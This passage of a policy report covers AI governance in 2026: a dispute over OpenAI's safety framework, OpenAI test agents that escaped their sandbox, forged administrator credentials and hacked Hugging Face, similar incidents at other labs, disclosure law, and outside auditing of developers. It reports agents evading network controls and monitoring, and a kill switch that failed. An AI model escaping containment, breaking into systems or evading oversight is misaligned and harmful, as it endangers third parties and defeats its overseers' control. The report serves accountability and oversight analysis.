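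OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. According to OpenAI, the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model both poses a high cybersecurity risk and can work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

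The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and it appears to have taken no public action on the complaint since. In the autumn it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, but *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, another AI company (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).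 The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a rule that OpenAI wrote requires, so a court hearing the case would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI probably broke its framework if high cybersecurity risk is enough to require the extra safeguards. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke the framework depends on tests that OpenAI chose and experts it employs.

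OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the rule first, since the law allows developers to weaken their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The dispute gives other companies another reason to keep their rules vague, but it also shows a benefit of disclosure. An outside group could compare OpenAI's published framework with its safety report, and it raised the problem within a week of the release. If OpenAI had kept both documents private, the public would probably never have heard of the problem.

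### Scores and actual safety

A checklist can show whether a company published something, but checking whether it is true usually requires access to the company's models, records or staff, which these researchers did not have. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for setting danger thresholds even if the thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack the necessary expertise.

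Companies can also break their promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing it. Conversely, a careful company that publishes little will score badly.

Companies' rankings also depend on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, because Meta makes firmer commitments on some points in its framework. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

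None of these studies tested whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. This would be difficult to test because catastrophes are rare and a company that monitors its models poorly may know of fewer incidents. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, which used evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The following month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The index's panel had credited the company with a broad set of tests and varied outside testers, but neither shows how securely a company runs its tests.

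## What did disclosure rules reveal when AI agents hacked another company?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and looked for the answers to the test. They took credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

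Little of what the public knows about the attack came from a disclosure law. Most of it came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary reports, journalists, outside researchers and a lawsuit.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives the fullest account of the weeks before the attack. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded that service, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, blocked the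 weakness they had found and told the software's maker. The tests resumed on July 7.

The agents were back online a day later and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

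The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company found out about the attack, but in both accounts it did not know while the attack was happening. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 about activity inside its network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In this account, OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour itself but needed Hugging Face's help to work out what its agents had done.

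OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, one day after making the connection but eight weeks after the first warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. No reporting rule could have made OpenAI disclose an attack it had not detected, but somebody at the company knew in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. A legal requirement to report that would have given the team a strong reason to tell its superiors.

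What a company detects also depends on which activity it monitors. After the attack, OpenAI ran the automated review system from its products on records of what the agents had done. The system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not been using it in these tests. OpenAI noticed at least one later problem much sooner. On September 20, an alert went off within 15 minutes after a model got around network filters during training, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

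The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis of the attack on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of what staff knew in May and June.

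### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

The attack probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported death, injury or catastrophic harm from it, so it could qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents forged administrator credentials, and OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world.

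KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. That reading may be too broad, because the exception is for tests designed to provoke the deception itself, and this one measured hacking skill. OpenAI could still argue that breaking through a security control is different from deceiving the company, or that stealing test answers does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no escape by AI agents had clearly met the state definition by the end of November.

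The public record does not show whether OpenAI filed a report with the state anyway. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include California's Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports to that office are confidential, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027, so the lack of a public report is not evidence that OpenAI failed to file one.

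The public would not have learned much from other parts of SB 53 either. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company did not have to publish a transparency report about it. If OpenAI misjudged the risk of using the model internally, its confidential summary to the state would have contained the same mistake.

Federal law leaves a similar gap. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it is material to investors. State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the incident is not material to investors and exposes no such information.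 OpenAI's announcement on July 21 therefore seems to have gone beyond what American law required.

### California's lawsuit

In a complaint filed on November 16, California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

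Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The complaint's first page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and neither IBTimes UK's account of the suit nor NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. Using the older laws helps the attorney general because he does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

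They also carry smaller fines. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. But the state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

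By OpenAI's own count, which the state cites in its complaint, the company had lost control of agents in testing on more than 80 occasions. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the figure counts losses of control, not all of which were cyberattacks on other companies, and it does not show how many did harm.

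The state says that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company responded to subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even an official with the legal power to demand documents had learned the number of incidents but little about them.

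OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

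### Other developers and other incidents

Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar problems. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search 141,000 records of test runs for such cases, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, but the agent missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that one in August while gathering records to share with METR. This is a small piece of evidence that preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents an internal search missed.

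Meta followed on August 5, disclosing that one of its models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular, a security startup. Irregular said the cause was a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

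In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for health statistics on June 18. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency responsible for the site. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach, then sent an email to a general public inbox. If both figures are right, OpenAI took more than seven weeks to notice the breach. A deadline that starts on discovery, like California's, would not count those weeks. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

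Sometimes a company knows about an incident and decides it does not need to disclose it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. Reuters revealed this in early September and reported that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to say so, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the shared software store RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

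Disclosure delays are common across the industry. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 publicly reported cases of agents causing harm their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The true delay is probably longer, because the list excludes incidents not yet disclosed.

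On September 16, OpenAI published a policy on when it will disclose such behaviour. The policy covers unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and safeguard failures, whether in training, testing or public use, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos*. OpenAI says it will sometimes publish before it knows the cause. The policy is much broader than SB 53 and seems to include both the German wiki and what the team saw in late May. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and its leaders settle any disagreement. It released six reports with the policy, the earliest about a test in October 2025, and said they were not a complete list. Two months later, the public learned from California's lawsuit that OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control.

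### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. That investigation seems to have been preliminary, because Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from December 4, 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

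OpenAI may not have had to report the attack in Europe either. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and Fischer and Presta note that the attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but this guidance is not binding. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act altogether, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

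The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. But the German wiki does not fit easily into any of the code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Still, the European system gave an official body a document it could reject as inadequate. In California, if OpenAI was right to think it owed the state no report, the attorney general had to begin with a subpoena.

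### How the definition changes the count

The number of incidents in 2026 ranges from none to tens of thousands, depending on how "incident" is defined. The highest figure comes from Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which repeats reporting by Axios. The counts in the table cover different companies and periods, so they cannot show which company is safest.

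| What counts as an incident | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any step by an OpenAI or Anthropic model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts | Tens of thousands under investigation | Anews |
| A loss of control over agents during OpenAI's tests | More than 80 | California Attorney General's Office |
| A publicly reported case of an agent doing harm that its operator did not intend, at any company | 59 | IT Brew |
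| An escape by AI agents that clearly meets the US state laws' definition | None | Fischer and Presta |

The largest number helps explain why legislators chose a narrow definition. Most of those episodes are not known to have caused any harm, and some come from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Reporting each one separately would create the flood of trivial reports that Bommasani and colleagues warn about. But a definition that leaves out a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company is too narrow to give officials much warning of a worse attack.

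A law could instead require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's computer system without permission, even if no one is hurt. That would cover Hugging Face, the Australian website and the companies that Gemini hacked, without including every failed attempt. It might not cover the German wiki, or the agent that OpenAI's staff saw on the internet in late May. To catch a warning as early as the one in May, the law would also have to count an escape from a test environment as an incident.

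## Who inspects AI developers, and with what access and powers?

Outside reviewers reading OpenAI's test records in May 2026 might have noticed that an agent was on the internet without permission, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They would have needed access to the records and the freedom to report what they found. In the United States, inspectors usually depend on the company they inspect for both.

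### Four kinds of inspector

Nonprofit research groups, such as METR, test models and examine companies' safety practices. Government institutes do similar work. Regulators enforce laws, and paid auditors check companies.

| Inspector | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | The developer | Mostly donors | What its agreement allows | Its conclusions, after redactions and sometimes only with the developer's approval | Nothing |
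| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | A government, though developers decide whether to cooperate | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Its findings, within its agreements with developers | Nothing |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission | Legislators | Taxpayers, or a charge on developers | What the law lets it demand | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Documents, access, changes or fines, depending on the law |
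| Hired auditor, such as those Illinois will require | The developer | The developer | What its contract and any audit law provide | Usually a summary | Nothing, though a state can fine a developer that fails to hire one |

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. But METR cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access the next time.

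Until this year, outside reviewers mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to test whether the model could work independently for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they reveal little about how the company protects its model weights or how its staff respond to warnings.

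The British government created what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand a model, so the institute has relied on agreements with developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the British and American institutes as well as private labs. The company gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. A government institute can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit lacks, and it does not need donors. But it answers to a government that may also want the country's AI companies to succeed.

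Hired auditors have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### What would count as an audit

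*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information, but most outside assessments still rely on public documents and products. A reader of a published test result often cannot tell the exact test conditions, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual, confidential contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the review.

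The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. To do this, they would need to interview staff, read records of decisions, and see how the company trains its models and divides its computing power. An auditor who tested only released products would miss risks from models the company uses internally.

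Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level leaves less for the reader to take on trust:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Readers must trust that this information is accurate and complete, and that there is no serious danger elsewhere in the company.
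- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess the organisation as a whole. They have a better chance of catching errors and exaggerations, but readers must trust that the company has not deliberately hidden something important.
- AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover more of the company's systems and processes. A company determined to deceive its auditors might still succeed.
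- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Readers would still have to trust the auditors' own competence and honesty.

Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the technical methods and organisations needed do not exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Even a good audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true.

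The paper also proposes rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly firm. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain work or influence if companies adopted its proposals.

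Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that someone could verify. Financial auditors and the companies they audit agree on what a profit is, but AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A good score on a behavioural test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

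This objection is strong for a claim such as "the risk of losing control of our model is low", where an auditor can offer little more than an informed opinion. It is weaker for claims about a company's conduct, such as that it ran the tests it promised. Checking those claims would catch a company that was ignoring its own rules, though it would not prove that a model is safe.

### Illinois's audit duty

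Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification. An audit could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the Midas Project had to rely on published documents alone. An auditor could have asked which safeguards were running on release day.

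The required audits only cover compliance, though, and the law leaves developers to write the frameworks they must comply with. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. Audits might even give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

In Illinois, the auditor must be independent, but the developer chooses it. The state has no accreditation body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, and few firms have the skills for the work. A developer may therefore have to choose between a small nonprofit with expertise in AI and a large consulting firm that is experienced in auditing but hopes to sell the developer other services.

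The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on how developers report, keep and publish the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The public will get a summary, but the law gives the attorney general no explicit right to see the full report, which is odd because only the attorney general can enforce the law. An official who suspected that a summary left out a serious failure would probably have to subpoena the rest, and California says its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little.

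### METR staff inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The idea gained support after the summer's hacking incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said they should have "editorial independence".

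Earlier in the negotiations, until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people interviewed by Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

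Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the networks). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

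METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. The right to object gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because readers will learn that it removed something. But readers cannot see the missing passage, so they still have to decide whom to believe.

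Anthropic had broader redaction rights over another METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but must rely on METR's judgement of much of it. Anthropic says that this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

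Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. A company can therefore advertise several outside evaluators while keeping a veto over what some of them publish.

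Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep the team, answer its questions or act on its advice.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12. Two months later, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are to receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, source code and training data.

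Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings.

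Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms of access. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and approves each member of the team. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

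OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

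Apollo has six people and four months to evaluate OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation rule could keep rumours out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning.

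OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious complaint may not want the company to know about the meeting. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

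The agreements also allow publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosure periods. Security researchers commonly give a software company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, so that criminals can't exploit it first. That reasoning applies to a gap in OpenAI's network controls, but much less to a finding that managers ignored a safety rule, which gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

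Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's role is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary technical help, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

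All four assignments mainly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI can detect that behavior. As thezvi notes, none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, so they are closer to evaluations than to audits. They could still reveal a great deal, because before this autumn outsiders rarely saw records from the training of a frontier model, and no American law required OpenAI to share them.

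### What governments can compel

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord.

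The accord has no penalties. A company could comply superficially by inviting an evaluator it likes to answer an easy question, and the evaluator would have no right to insist on a harder one. A state might still sue a company that advertised independent reviews and then obstructed them. California is already bringing a similar case against OpenAI, partly over the company's public assurances about its testing.

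New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and so has experience with the kind of inspection that Anthropic cites as a model. But at first the office will mostly review paperwork, and it will depend on what developers notice and choose to report.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules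 on general-purpose models.

The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. No American evaluator has comparable powers. If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to release, it could publish that opinion, but Anthropic could release the model anyway.

These European powers are new, and they depend on officials knowing what to ask for. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow up on a colleague's remark, while a Commission official usually starts with a written request. The Act's research exemption may also limit inspections of models that a developer has never put on the market. The Commission could order OpenAI to withdraw a product from Europe but might have no right to examine a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

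## What have outside reviewers of AI found, and what changed afterwards?

The clearest example of an outside review that changed AI products is a 2018 audit of face-analysis software. The reviewers did not need the companies' permission because anyone could buy access to the software, and its mistakes were easy to count. Reviewers of frontier models usually have neither advantage. The audit also concerned discrimination, so it is evidence about societal risk, not catastrophic risk.

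### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. The products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but they misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

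Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. By then all three companies had released new versions. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar software but had not been named in the first audit.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
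| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos could also have read about the problem in 2018, but their products still did about as badly as the other companies' products had before the audit. This suggests companies respond more to criticism of their own product than to news of a problem in their industry. The evidence is limited because nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products the first time, so they may have improved too. The three named companies also knew what kind of test their products had failed, so the products may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

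The companies could use a known remedy and train the software on more varied photographs, but a developer that learns its model might deceive people has no equally dependable fix.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make audits of this kind routine with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

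The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence.

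Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because many may not use automated hiring tools, and those that do have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if it largely determines the decision, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. A company whose recruiters also read the applications can conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

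Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

Officials had trouble finding violations too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one that had not complied. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, as it reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law in any case, because rejected applicants often don't know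 that software was involved.

Illinois's audit law for frontier developers avoids part of this problem. It covers companies based on their computing power and revenue, so a large developer cannot easily argue that it is exempt.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

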